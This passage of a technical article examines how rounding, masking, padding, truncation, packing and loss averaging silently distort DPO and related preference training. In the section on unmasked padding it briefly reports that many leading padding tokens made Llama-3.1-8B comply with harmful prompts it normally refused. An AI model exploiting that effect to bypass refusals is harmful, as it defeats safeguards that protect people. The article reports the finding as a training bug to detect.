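so the only trace of the factor is a smaller $\delta$. Kingma and Ba's default is $\delta=10^{-8}$, which is negligible for a weight with typical gradients of $10^{-4}$. For a weight with gradients around $10^{-8}$, the factor of 8/7 makes the step about 7% larger.

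The factor has to stay constant for the whole run. Suppose gradients have been steady and a change in the loss suddenly makes them ten times larger. Adam's average of the gradient adapts within tens of steps, but its average of the squared gradient takes about a thousand, so ten steps after the change, updates are nearly five times their usual size.

Gradient clipping can also keep Adam from cancelling the factor. Many training programs shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold, often 1. A gradient of length 0.9 passes through unchanged, but multiplied by 8/7 it has length 1.03 and shrinks to 1. Clipping removes the factor from large gradients but not from small ones, which changes the relative weight of different batches in Adam's averages. If clipping affects every batch or none, the factor still cancels.

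A KL term in the loss is a more common obstacle, because the factor multiplies the advantages but not the penalty. With eight samples per prompt, switching from the leave-one-out baseline to the group mean shrinks the reward term by an eighth, which has the same effect on the balance between the two terms as raising $\beta$ by 14%. With two samples, the switch is equivalent to doubling $\beta$. Adam cannot undo this because it rescales the sum of the two terms, which keeps their proportions the same. If the program instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing the baseline, the factor multiplies both terms and the balance does not change.

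Even where Adam cancels the factor in exact arithmetic, the two runs may not match bit for bit. Doubling a floating-point number normally changes only its exponent, so it causes no rounding. But binary floating point cannot represent 8/7 exactly, and multiplying by it introduces new rounding errors.

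## Log-probabilities, margins and weights in low precision

Rounding enters a DPO update at every stage between the model's raw outputs and its stored weights, but it does far more harm at some stages than at others. Most training programs use mixed precision, running the large matrix multiplications in BF16 and a few operations that are sensitive to rounding in FP32. The loss formula does not specify which operations need FP32, so implementations differ. The example in this section is a single pair of responses, each about 300 tokens long, with $\beta=0.1$.

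### From logits to the log-probability of a response

At each position the model computes a logit $z_v$, an unnormalized score, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the log-probability of the token that actually occurs is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=z_{y_t}-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 lie 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit of that size by up to 0.06. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), a study of the company's own training library, derives the approximate effect on the log-probability:

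$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\approx\delta z_{y_t}-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\,\delta z_v$$

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, so an error shared by every logit cancels. When a token's probability is near 1, its logit dominates the log-sum-exp, so the error in that logit nearly cancels too. A rare token's logit contributes little to the log-sum-exp, so most of its error remains. When Hugging Face compared FP32 and BF16 passes through the same small model during a GRPO run, tokens with log-probabilities below −20 had errors of 0.5 to 1, roughly fifty times those of common tokens. DPO usually lowers the probability of rejected responses, so the errors in their log-probabilities probably grow during training.

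Converting the logits to FP32 before the softmax prevents further loss of precision, but it can't restore digits that the last matrix multiplication rounded away. Reward models have a similar problem because they end in a single score. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) found that BF16 scores produced many false ties in rerankers, models that score documents for a search query. The ties were enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Computing only the final score in higher precision nearly recovered the FP32 ordering, with negligible extra computation. In a reward model, a false tie would give a pair a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, regardless of the small difference between the two responses.

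The next step adds up the token log-probabilities. If a program keeps the running total in BF16, then once the total reaches −256, later tokens with a probability above 37% no longer change it. Their log-probabilities are between −1 and 0, which is less than half the gap of 2 between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so the additions are rounded away. Summation routines usually avoid this by accumulating in FP32, but a program may still store the finished sum in BF16. At magnitudes between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even integers, so a log-probability of −301.3 becomes −302.

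### The preference margin

That error is only 0.2% of the total, but the margin is a small difference between large numbers. The table shows a pair where all four roundings shift the margin in the same direction.

| | Exact | Stored in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, preferred response | −301.3 | −302 |
| Policy, rejected response | −344.8 | −344 |
| Reference, preferred response | −304.9 | −304 |
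| Reference, rejected response | −341.2 | −342 |
| Margin before multiplying by $\beta$ | 7.2 | 4 |
| Margin $m$ | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Each rounding can add an error of up to 1, so with $\beta=0.1$ the four roundings together can change the argument of the logistic function by up to 0.4. For responses with log-probabilities between −512 and −1,024, they can change it by up to 0.8.

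DPO tolerates this rounding fairly well. Automatic differentiation treats the conversion to BF16 as if its derivative were 1, so the rounding changes the pair's weight but not the direction of its gradient. An error of 0.4 in the margin changes the weight by at most 0.1.

IPO is more sensitive to rounding. Its loss, given in Lambert's *Lecture 6*, is the squared distance between the unscaled margin and a target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 here. The exact margin of 7.2 is above the target, so a training step should reduce it, but the rounded margin of 4 is below the target, so the step increases the margin instead.

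The problem is easy to miss because it is absent at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model assign the same log-probabilities. These round identically, so the margin is exactly zero. Later, a policy log-probability that has changed by 0.3 either rounds to the same value as before or jumps by 2, which moves the margin by 0.2. Keeping the four log-probabilities per pair in FP32 prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

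### The log-sigmoid and log(1 − p)

Even in FP32, a program can fail by evaluating a correct formula in the wrong order. Suppose the margin is $z=-100$ and the program first computes $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{100})$. The exponential is about $2.7\times10^{43}$, which is above the largest FP32 number, so it overflows to infinity. The logistic function becomes 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The gradient is no better: the chain rule multiplies an infinite derivative by a zero one, which gives NaN ("not a number"), and one optimizer step can spread that to every weight. The rearranged form

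$$\log\sigma(z)=\min(z,0)-\log\big(1+e^{-|z|}\big)$$

never takes the exponential of a positive number. It gives −100, and the derivative is 1, as it should be. The code in Lambert's textbook chapter calls PyTorch's `logsigmoid` function, which takes care of this.

The loss can still overflow when written as a single logarithm. The blog post *Continued musing on DPO* gives it as $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is mathematically equivalent but also overflows at $z=-100$ if coded literally. Mächler (2012), in *Accurately Computing log(1 − exp(− |a|))*, worked out which expression to use in each range for 64-bit numbers. For example, when $x$ is above about 33, $\log(1+e^x)$ rounds to $x$.

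The two-step version fails at margins below about −88 in FP32 and below about −11 in FP16. Margins do reach the FP16 limit in size. A user in the forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation* reported scores that rose to 15 for preferred responses and fell to −35 for rejected ones. A pair with those scores in the wrong order would have a margin of −50.

ORPO has a second weak point, the term $\log(1-P)$ in its log-odds, where $P=e^u$ and $u$ is the average log-probability per token. When the model is nearly certain of a response, $P$ is close to 1 and the subtraction $1-P$ loses most of its significant digits. For $u=-0.001$, the correct value of $\log(1-P)$ is −6.9, but BF16 rounds $P=0.999$ to 1, so the program takes the logarithm of zero. In FP32 this happens only when $|u|$ is below about $3\times10^{-8}$.

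Mächler's remedy uses two standard library functions, expm1 for $e^x-1$ and log1p for $\log(1+x)$, which stay accurate when $x$ is tiny. With $a=-u$,

$$\log(1-e^{-a})=\begin{cases}\log(-\mathrm{expm1}(-a)) & 0<a\le\log 2\\ \mathrm{log1p}(-e^{-a}) & a>\log 2\end{cases}$$

Neither branch works for every value of $a$. In 64-bit arithmetic at $a=10^{-20}$, the first correctly gives −46.05, while the second gives minus infinity. The remedy helps even when $u$ is in BF16, because BF16 represents −0.001 to within half a percent and the digits are lost only when the program computes $P$.

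Lambert's lecture defines the odds with the probability of the whole response instead of the per-token average. That version rarely hits this problem, because $e^{-301.3}$ rounds to zero in FP32, which is harmless since $\log(1-0)=0$. But it is a different objective from the one Hong and colleagues published.

### The gradient and the stored weight

The backward pass starts from the loss and reaches the logits first. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the DPO gradient at this point. For the preferred response it is

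$$\frac{\partial\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial z_{t,v}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y_{w,t}]-\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{w,<t})\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for all others. The rejected response has the same expression with the opposite sign. At the start of training, $\beta\sigma(-m)$ is 0.05, so a token with probability $10^{-7}$ that does not occur has a gradient of $5\times10^{-9}$. FP16 rounds that to zero unless the program uses loss scaling. BF16 has the range to hold it, but BF16 is worse for tokens the model is sure of: a probability of 0.999 becomes 1, and a gradient that should be proportional to 0.001 vanishes.

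The gradient then passes back through every layer, with more rounding at each matrix multiplication, and Adam turns the result into a weight change. When that change is added to the weight, the entire update can be lost to rounding. In the earlier example of a BF16 weight near 0.02, the nearest representable values are about 0.00012 away, so at a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam's step is about sixty times too small to move the weight. With an FP32 master copy, the BF16 weight changes after about 61 steps in the same direction.

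At the same learning rate, BF16 weights below about 0.0005 do move, some of them by nearly twice the intended amount. Training without a master copy therefore changes which weights get updated, as well as slowing training down.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes accumulating updates in FP32 as standard practice for all language-model training, but this step is easy to omit by accident. Many DPO experiments use Hugging Face's TRL library. According to its documentation, *DPO Trainer*, TRL loads the weights in FP32 if the user passes the model's name. If the user instead loads the model first and passes the object, recent versions of the loading function take the number format from the model's configuration file, which is often BF16. Both scripts have the same objective, but at TRL's default DPO learning rate of 0.000001, the second can lose most of its updates to rounding.

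Hugging Face ran a GRPO experiment on a trivial task in which shorter responses earned a higher reward, so the best policy was to stop immediately. With FP32 weights and BF16 arithmetic, training succeeded at a learning rate of 0.000001. With BF16 weights, it failed at that rate but succeeded at 0.00001. Lost updates are the likelier cause of this failure. Hugging Face attributes the failures in its study to differences in precision between the trainer and the sampler, but both used BF16 in this run.

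Stochastic rounding is one way to manage without an FP32 copy. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. An update of 0.000001 to a weight near 0.02 then has a 0.8% chance of moving it by 0.00012. This matches exact arithmetic only on average, and only for a single addition. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes pretraining runs that store the weights, gradients and optimizer averages in BF16 and deliberately omit this and similar remedies.

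### Why the loss must start at ln 2

The initial DPO loss, which training already computes, is a test for many of these errors. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is zero before the first update, so every pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2\approx0.693$ for any data and any $\beta$.

The test has to use the first step alone. By default TRL prints averages over ten steps, which include the effect of several updates. The average loss is not very sensitive to errors in the margins, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The individual margins are more informative, and so is the accuracy that TRL prints, which Hugging Face defines as the share of pairs whose preferred response has the higher score. When all margins are exactly zero, neither response in any pair has the higher score, so the accuracy is 0%. A first-step accuracy near 50% means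 that something has disturbed the margins, even though it may look more natural than 0%.

One common cause is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. If dropout is active in the policy but not in the reference model, or in both with different random choices, the two models give different log-probabilities even when their weights are identical. TRL turns dropout off in both models by default.

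The test can miss dropout in LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports using DPO with LoRA and a dropout rate of 0.05 in the added matrices. In the usual LoRA setup, one matrix of each pair starts at zero, so the pair contributes nothing at first, with or without dropout. The loss therefore starts at exactly ln 2, and dropout noise appears only after the first update.

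Precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities can also change results. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute these values once, store them and remove the model from memory, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory use by half. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but TRL lets the user choose a different batch size for the precomputation, and batch size can affect the rounding of a forward pass. Precision matters more than batch size. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared models that ran the same weights in BF16 and in FP16 and always chose the most probable token. The outputs differed on 59% of mathematics prompts and 64–70% of coding prompts, but they always agreed when both configurations ran in FP32.

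Hugging Face's measurements give a rough estimate of the effect on DPO. At the first step of its GRPO run, the difference between FP32 and BF16 log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.043 per token. If these differences are independent, their sum over 300 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the margin of a pair has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Individual losses would then typically lie between 0.64 and 0.75, but the batch average would be 0.694, so close to ln 2 (0.693) that a casual check would miss the discrepancy.

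These errors do not average out over training, because a stored reference value has the same error every time its pair is used. The effect resembles Offset DPO, a variant in Lambert's lecture that requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount, except that here the amount is a random rounding error.

A similar test in reinforcement learning is to check that the policy ratio is 1 before any update. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a troubleshooting guide for a training library, describes runs in which this ratio averaged 0.99996. The program computed log-probabilities from FP32 samples but stored the samples in BF16, so the trainer later recomputed the log-probabilities from slightly different values.

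Rounding is too small to explain a starting loss far from 0.693. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports DPO training losses that began at about 7. Summing the loss over ten pairs would harmlessly give a starting value of 6.9, but an additional loss term or the wrong reference model could give a similar figure. Distinguishing these causes requires checking the margins, not just the loss.

### Evidence from training runs

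There appears to be no published comparison of DPO or reward-model training runs that differ only in precision, so there is little evidence of how much precision changes the results. DPO papers usually report a single setting. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a large comparison of preference datasets, used BF16 mixed precision for all its runs, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) used FP16 mixed precision for all of its own. The effect of precision therefore can't be seen within either paper, and comparing the two doesn't isolate it because they also differ in other ways.

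The closest controlled test for language models is an older one that used RLHF with a separate reward model. *FP8-LM* (2023) compared BF16 with a mixed-precision scheme based on 8-bit numbers, keeping all other settings fixed. The 8-bit model scored 72.42 against BF16's 72.05 on one benchmark and 6.04 against 6.16 on another. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so there is no sign of harm, though two benchmark averages could hide changes in specific behaviours.

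A test outside language modelling gave a very different result. *Structure-Aware Numerical Stabilization for Half-Precision Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trained PPO on six control tasks with five random seeds each, storing weights, gradients and optimizer averages in either FP16 or BF16. The BF16 version achieved 10.7% to 79.6% of the FP16 version's return, depending on the task, as measured by the area under the learning curve. This gap is consistent with the loss of small updates, but the study did not track individual updates or establish the cause. Small control networks may also respond differently from language models, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much a DPO run would lose.

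## Padding, masking, packing and position numbers

A starting loss of ln 2 shows that the policy and the reference model give the same scores, but both may be scoring the wrong tokens. A training program usually prepares each batch once and passes it to both models, so an error in the batch affects both equally. Every margin still starts at zero, and the loss is still ln 2.

GPUs process a batch as a rectangular array of tokens, but responses differ in length. The usual solution is to fill the shorter rows with a padding token until they match the longest. An example in Hugging Face's documentation for TRL has the prompts [1, 2, 3] and [7, 8] and the rejected responses [6] and [11, 12, 13], where each number stands for a token and 0 is padding. TRL pads the prompts on the left and the responses on the right, which keeps each prompt next to its response:

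- [1, 2, 3] + [6, 0, 0]
- [0, 7, 8] + [11, 12, 13]

### What the two masks do

The attention mask controls which tokens the model can use as context. In the attention step, each token computes a score for every earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The mask replaces the scores of padding tokens with minus infinity, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

The loss mask $M_t$ controls which predictions count. It is 1 for the tokens of the response, including the end-of-text token, and 0 for the prompt and the padding. If $s$ is the whole row, the log-probability of the response is

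$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t M_t\,\log\pi_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

If the attention mask and loss mask are both correct, running responses in a padded batch is exactly equivalent to running them one by one. Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, and the attention mask gives padding zero weight. Real tokens therefore have the same internal values in every layer as they would without padding, provided their position numbers also match. The loss mask discards the outputs at padding positions. The gradients match too, unless the loss divides by a token count that changes with the batch.

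Unmasked padding is harmful on the left of a sequence but harmless on the right, because a language model's tokens attend only to earlier tokens. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put padding tokens in front of prompts and left them unmasked. Four were enough to sharply reduce the quality of Llama-2-7B's text, while the Gemma models hardly got worse. With 128, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 77.5% of harmful prompts, most of which it refused when there were fewer than 32. A preference trainer that failed to mask left padding would score responses to prompts that begin with padding tokens, and the number of these tokens would depend on the other rows in the batch. This fault can be detected by computing a response's log-probability alone and then in a padded batch, both in FP32. The two values should agree to several digits.

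### Errors in the loss mask

Some models have no padding token, so programs often pad with the end-of-text token. If the loss mask then excludes every padding token, it also excludes the end-of-text token that ends each response. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn that a model trained this way often continues a summary without stopping. To avoid this, they use a separate padding token.

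The same error in DPO removes part of the preference. Suppose the prompt is "Is 7 prime?", the preferred response is "Yes." and the rejected response is "Yes. Definitely." The table gives invented log-probabilities from partway through training.

| Response | Token | Policy | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Yes | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| | . | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| | end of text | −0.5 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
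| Rejected | Yes | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| | . | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| | Definitely | −2.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| | . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| | end of text | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

With the correct mask, the differences add up to +0.8 for the preferred response and −0.9 for the rejected one, so the margin is 1.7 before multiplying by $\beta$. If the mask leaves out the end-of-text tokens, the margin is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. At $\beta=0.1$, this changes the pair's weight only from 0.46 to 0.48, which is too small a difference to notice in a log.

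The gradient changes much more. The two responses first differ after "Yes.", where one stops and the other continues with "Definitely". At the start of training, the correct loss pushes the logit of the end-of-text token up and the logit of "Definitely" down by equal amounts, and doesn't push on any other logit. If we call that amount 1, the faulty loss pushes "Definitely" down by 0.8, the end-of-text token up by only 0.3, and all other tokens up by a total of 0.5. The model still learns to avoid "Definitely", but gets a much weaker signal to stop.

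The opposite error is to count padding tokens. The preferred response is two tokens shorter, so its row has two more padding tokens. If the policy assigns each padding token a log-probability 0.5 lower than the reference model does, the margin falls from 1.7 to 0.7. Training then depends on how much padding the program adds to each response.

Counting the prompt's tokens is harmless in DPO. Both responses follow the same prompt, so its log-probability is the same in both sums and cancels from the margin and the gradient. It doesn't generally cancel in SimPO, which averages over tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and the preferred and rejected responses have 50 and 200 tokens, both averaging −1. The two responses should score equally, but including the prompt changes their averages to −1.67 and −1.33, so the longer, rejected response scores higher.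 In supervised training, counting the prompt trains the model to write users' messages as well as answers. TRL added an option to mask users' prompts in chat data, according to the release notes *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*.

Sharing one token for padding and end of text can also damage a reward model without affecting its loss mask. Huang and colleagues' reward model takes its score from the token just before the first padding token, which should be the end-of-text token. If the two tokens are the same, the end-of-text token is mistaken for padding and the score is taken one position too early. In one of their examples, the score is 0.65 at the end-of-text token and 0.24 at the question mark before it.

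In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 reported that a training recipe masked tokens in this way, but that the resulting model still seemed able to end its turns. The error disappears if the program builds the mask from the lengths of the prompt and the response instead of searching for a token. The code under review in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (albertvillanova, 2026) shows that TRL's DPO trainer did this by March 2026. A reliable check is to print the tokens whose loss mask is 1, which should be exactly the response, with one end-of-text token last.

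### Truncation of pairs

By default, TRL limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens. Suppose a prompt has 900 tokens, the preferred response has 100 and the rejected one has 300. Only the rejected sequence exceeds the limit, by 176 tokens, and there are two ways to shorten it.

Cutting the end of the longer response makes the loss compare a finished answer with an unfinished one. If the longer response is the preferred one, training raises the probability of a response without its ending. Cutting the start keeps both responses whole but removes 176 tokens from one copy of the prompt, often including the instructions. The two responses then answer different prompts, so the term $Z(x)$ no longer cancels and leaving it out of the loss is no longer justified.

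In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer reported a bug in TRL 0.16.0 with a worse effect. The trainer padded the batch on the right, then kept only the last 1,024 columns. If the longest sequence has 2,000 tokens, this removes the first 976 columns. A 600-token sequence in the same batch needs no truncation, but it loses every real token.

When a response is lost, its loss mask is zero everywhere and its log-probability is 0 under both models. If the preferred response was lost, the pair only trains the model to make the rejected response less likely, and if the rejected response was lost, the pair only trains it to make the preferred one more likely. The loss stays finite, so training continues. jdebaer found the bug after seeing NaN in the logs, which came from averaging the logits of zero tokens. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, custom code must truncate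 before padding, and the trainer does not truncate afterwards.

Libraries also differ in how they handle sequences that are too long. In March 2026 albertvillanova proposed that TRL always keep the start of a sequence. In the discussion, qgallouedec, another member of the project, compared several libraries. Torchtune cuts the end by default, Axolotl drops pairs that are too long, and OpenRLHF replaces the last remaining token with the end-of-text token. The OpenRLHF rule ensures that every response has an end-of-text token, but it trains the model on responses that stop mid-sentence. TRL kept the setting that controls which part to keep, but changed the default from the end to the start and deprecated keeping the end. The same script can therefore train on different text after an upgrade. Counting the pairs above the limit before training shows whether this matters, and dropping them avoids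 the problem but loses some data.

### Packed sequences

Packing avoids padding by joining several sequences end to end in one row. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) adds a block-diagonal attention mask, so that tokens attend only within their own sequence. In *Enhancing Training Efficiency Using Packing with Flash Attention* (2024), Kundu, Lee and colleagues mark the boundaries by restarting the position numbers. For example, sequences of 4, 8, 5 and 11 tokens become one row of 28 tokens, numbered 0–3, 0–7, 0–4 and 0–10. The first token of each sequence doesn't count in the loss, because otherwise the model would learn to predict the start of one example from the end of the previous one.

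Without boundaries between packed sequences, each response has unrelated text in its context. In a preference batch, that text may instead be the other response to the same prompt. The later response can then attend to the earlier one, and the model can predict shared phrases by copying. Copying helps the policy and the reference model equally at the start of training, so the starting loss is still ln 2.

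It's unclear how much harm missing boundaries do in practice. Kundu and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, and for Llama-2 the validation loss was 1.266 with padding and 1.579 with packing and no boundaries. But packing also cut the number of updates from about 312 to 37. Packing with boundaries and the same small number of updates gave a loss of 1.578, so nearly the whole gap came from having fewer updates. Marking the boundaries lowered the loss for Falcon from 2.585 to 2.415 but raised it for Phi-2 from 3.375 to 3.464. *Mixture-of-Instructions* (2024) found that attention between packed examples reduced performance on complex reasoning but could improve code and mathematics. These were all supervised runs, and the copying problem in preference pairs could be more serious.

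According to Hugging Face's *Padding-free training*, when boundary information is missing, the kernels process the whole batch as a single sequence without an error or warning. Restarted position numbers are enough to mark the boundaries for standard attention, but models with linear attention, such as Qwen3.5, do not use them and need the boundaries in another form. A program that worked with one model can therefore start mixing sequences when the user switches to another. One test is to change a token in the first sequence of a row and recompute the log-probabilities of the later sequences, which should stay the same.

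### Position numbers that count padding

Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each absolute position and add it to the embedding of the token at that position. If a response of $L$ tokens is left-padded to width $T$ and the program numbers the columns from zero, the real tokens get positions $T-L$ to $T-1$ instead of 0 to $L-1$. The model then receives a different input even though the attention mask is correct. In the forum thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi put four masked padding tokens in front of "Hello, my dog is cute". GPT-2, which had continued the unpadded sentence sensibly, then repeated "hello".

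Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers from scratch and found that changing only the padded width changed about 10% of the predicted labels. All the changes were in models based on GPT-2, which were padded on the left, and none were in models padded on the right. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. No labels changed in a left-padded Qwen3 model, which represents position differently, so left padding alone was not the cause.

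When position numbers count padding, preference training teaches the model to write responses at positions that depend on the lengths of other sequences in the batch, and these positions may differ at generation time. A user in *Batch generation with GPT2* pointed out that Hugging Face's generation function corrected the positions for padding but the forward pass used in training did not. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) shows that OpenAI's original RLHF code made the correction itself. For a prompt with one real token and two padding tokens, followed by a three-token response, the positions were 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the padding did not advance the count. Comparing a sequence's log-probabilities at different padded widths in FP32 exposes the error.

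### Changes that affect only rounding

Even when the masks, boundaries and positions are correct, padding can change the rounding, because a wider row can make the GPU use a different kernel or add the terms of a sum in a different order. TRL's option to train without padding also changes the kernel. Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on average loss is small. When they packed each micro-batch with boundaries and kept the number of updates the same as with padding, the validation loss of each of the ten models differed by at most 0.008 between the two methods, and neither method was always better.

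Left and right padding should also be equivalent in most current language models, because they use rotary position embeddings. These models don't add a position vector. Attention scores come from the product of a query vector $q$ for the token that attends and a key vector $k$ for the token it attends to. The model splits both vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score is

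$$A_{ij}=(R_iq)^\top(R_jk)=q^\top R_{j-i}\,k$$

Only the distance $j-i$ remains. Left padding adds the same number to both positions, so the score should not change.

In BF16, shifting two tokens' positions by the same amount can change their rotary attention score. Training programs commonly compute the rotation in FP32 but round the rotated vectors to BF16 before multiplying them, and the rounding error depends on absolute position. Suppose $q=k=(1,0)$ and the rotation is one radian per position. If both tokens are at position 0, their dot product is exactly 1. At position 1, both vectors become (0.5403, 0.8415), which BF16 rounds to (0.5391, 0.8398), and the dot product is 0.996.

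In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding the same number to every position changes the attention weights in LLaMA-2-7B. They used 50 texts of 4,096 tokens and shifts from 0 to 2,000, and compared the weights with those at a shift of 16. The weights changed substantially in BF16, but the effect disappeared in FP32. A randomly initialized model in BF16 showed a much smaller change, so pretraining amplifies the problem. Most of the difference was in the attention to the first token, and the difference in that token's scores grew as they lengthened the texts from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

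In DPO, a response's log-probability can depend slightly on how much padding precedes it, unless the program numbers only the real tokens. If the program also numbers padding and precomputes the reference log-probabilities in batches with different padding, the same tokens get different positions in the policy and the reference model, and the margins no longer start at exactly zero. In reinforcement learning, the same shift in positions can make the sampler and the trainer compute different log-probabilities for the same tokens.

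Wang and colleagues also compared trained models. They packed documents with correct boundaries and either restarted the position numbers for each document or let them run on. The two methods are mathematically equivalent with rotary embeddings. After training on sequences of 128,000 tokens, the model with restarted numbers scored 65.75 on RULER, a test of long-context skills, and the other scored 64.31. On shorter tests of 64,000 tokens, the scores were 73.34 and 70.87. They conclude that inconsistent positions for the first token hurt training in BF16.

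Their other runs are less convincing. With training sequences of 64,000 tokens, restarting the position numbers scored 70.03 against 69.97 at full length, but 74.18 against 74.70 at 32,000 tokens. Each score is an average over five checkpoints from the last 50 steps of one run, so it does not measure variation between runs. They also did not repeat the training comparison in FP32. The attention measurements establish that BF16 breaks the relative property, but the benchmark gaps could partly reflect how runs ordinarily diverge when they round differently.

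## Averaging over tokens, sequences and micro-batches

A batch produces one loss value for each token the loss mask includes. The program adds these values and divides to get a single number, and the divisor determines each token's weight. If the program computes the average in pieces, a token's weight can depend on which piece it is in.

### One batch in two pieces

Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization*, a documentation page for a training library, uses an example with 900 counted tokens in one part of a batch and 100 in the other. Call the sums of their token losses $S_1$ and $S_2$. The mean over all tokens and the mean of the two means are

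$$\frac{S_1+S_2}{1000}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\left(\frac{S_1}{900}+\frac{S_2}{100}\right)=\frac{S_1}{1800}+\frac{S_2}{200}$$

In the first version, every token has a weight of 1/1000. In the second, each token has a weight of 1/1800 in the large part and 1/200 in the small part, which is nine times as much. If the average loss is 2.0 in the large part and 1.0 in the small part, the first version gives a loss of 1.9 and the second gives 1.5.

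The parts can be micro-batches that one GPU processes in turn, or shares of the batch that several GPUs (data-parallel workers) process at once. Distributed training software normally averages the workers' gradients, which gives the second formula if each worker has already divided by its own token count. Together AI's library avoids this. Before any other computation, the workers add up their token counts to get the global total. The library then multiplies each micro-batch's mean loss by that micro-batch's share of the total, here 0.9 or 0.1, and the workers sum their gradients instead of averaging them.

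This is easy to get wrong. A diagram on the same page shows the sum of the token losses multiplied by 0.9 and 0.1, but the code multiplies the mean. Taken literally, the diagram would give each token in the large part nine times the weight of a token in the small part, which is the original error in reverse.

### The gradient-accumulation error

For years, common training software divided each micro-batch's loss by its own token count and then divided by the number of micro-batches. The result matches the full-batch loss only if every micro-batch has the same number of counted tokens. Unsloth, which makes a fine-tuning library, made the problem widely known with its post *Bugs in LLM Training* (15 October 2024). The post credits Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it a week before the post. *Enabling Large Batch Size Training for DNN Models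 Beyond the Memory Limit* (2021) had also proved that adding up micro-batch gradients does not reproduce the full-batch gradient unless the loss is normalized.

Users ran into the error without recognizing it. In the forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, someone training an image captioner on batches of 64 got a first-step loss of 4.0953 with four micro-batches and 4.0978 with sixteen, with dropout off and the data in the same order. The user eventually traced the gap to captions of different lengths. If captions of 7 and 10 tokens share a micro-batch, their summed loss is divided by 17, but if they are in separate micro-batches, their losses are divided by 7 and 10 before being averaged.

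Accumulating the gradients in FP32 produced the same discrepancy, which counts against the popular theory that rounding caused it. When Unsloth removed the divisor and trained on the plain sum, the loss curves for all the splits coincided. The fault was therefore in the objective, which had been wrongly assumed to be the same for every split.

Unsloth also measured how the faulty average affects the trained weights. It trained LoRA matrices on the same batches of 16, split into different numbers of micro-batches, and computed how far the resulting weights were from those trained on the full batch. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068. With the faulty average, the distance was 0.0196 to 0.0286 and grew with the number of micro-batches. Unsloth says its correction reduces the error by more than a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, since 0.0068 is about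 a quarter of 0.0286. The post doesn't report whether the models behaved differently.

The faulty average can give a lower loss than the correct one, as the example with losses of 2.0 and 1.0 shows, although the post claims that it always gives a higher loss. The post's proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, so that short sequences have a higher loss per token. This may often be roughly true, because tokens early in a text have little context to predict them from.

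There is some evidence that the error affected performance. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes a gap between models fine-tuned with the project's own code and models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips. The team attributed most of the gap to this averaging and generally switched to summing token losses, which gives each token a weight of 1 however the batch is split. A sum is much larger than a mean, so they searched for a new learning rate and found that 0.000005 worked best.

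Unsloth and Hugging Face had corrected Hugging Face's training code by 17 October 2024. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, the code counts the prediction targets across all micro-batches in an update and passes the total to the loss function. For a language model, this count excludes the first token of every sequence because there is no earlier token to predict it from.

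The correction does not apply to custom loss functions that don't accept the total. For these, the program still divides the loss by the number of micro-batches, so a function that returns a mean per micro-batch has the old error. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee misread the new argument as the batch size times the number of accumulation steps, which is a number of sequences, not tokens.

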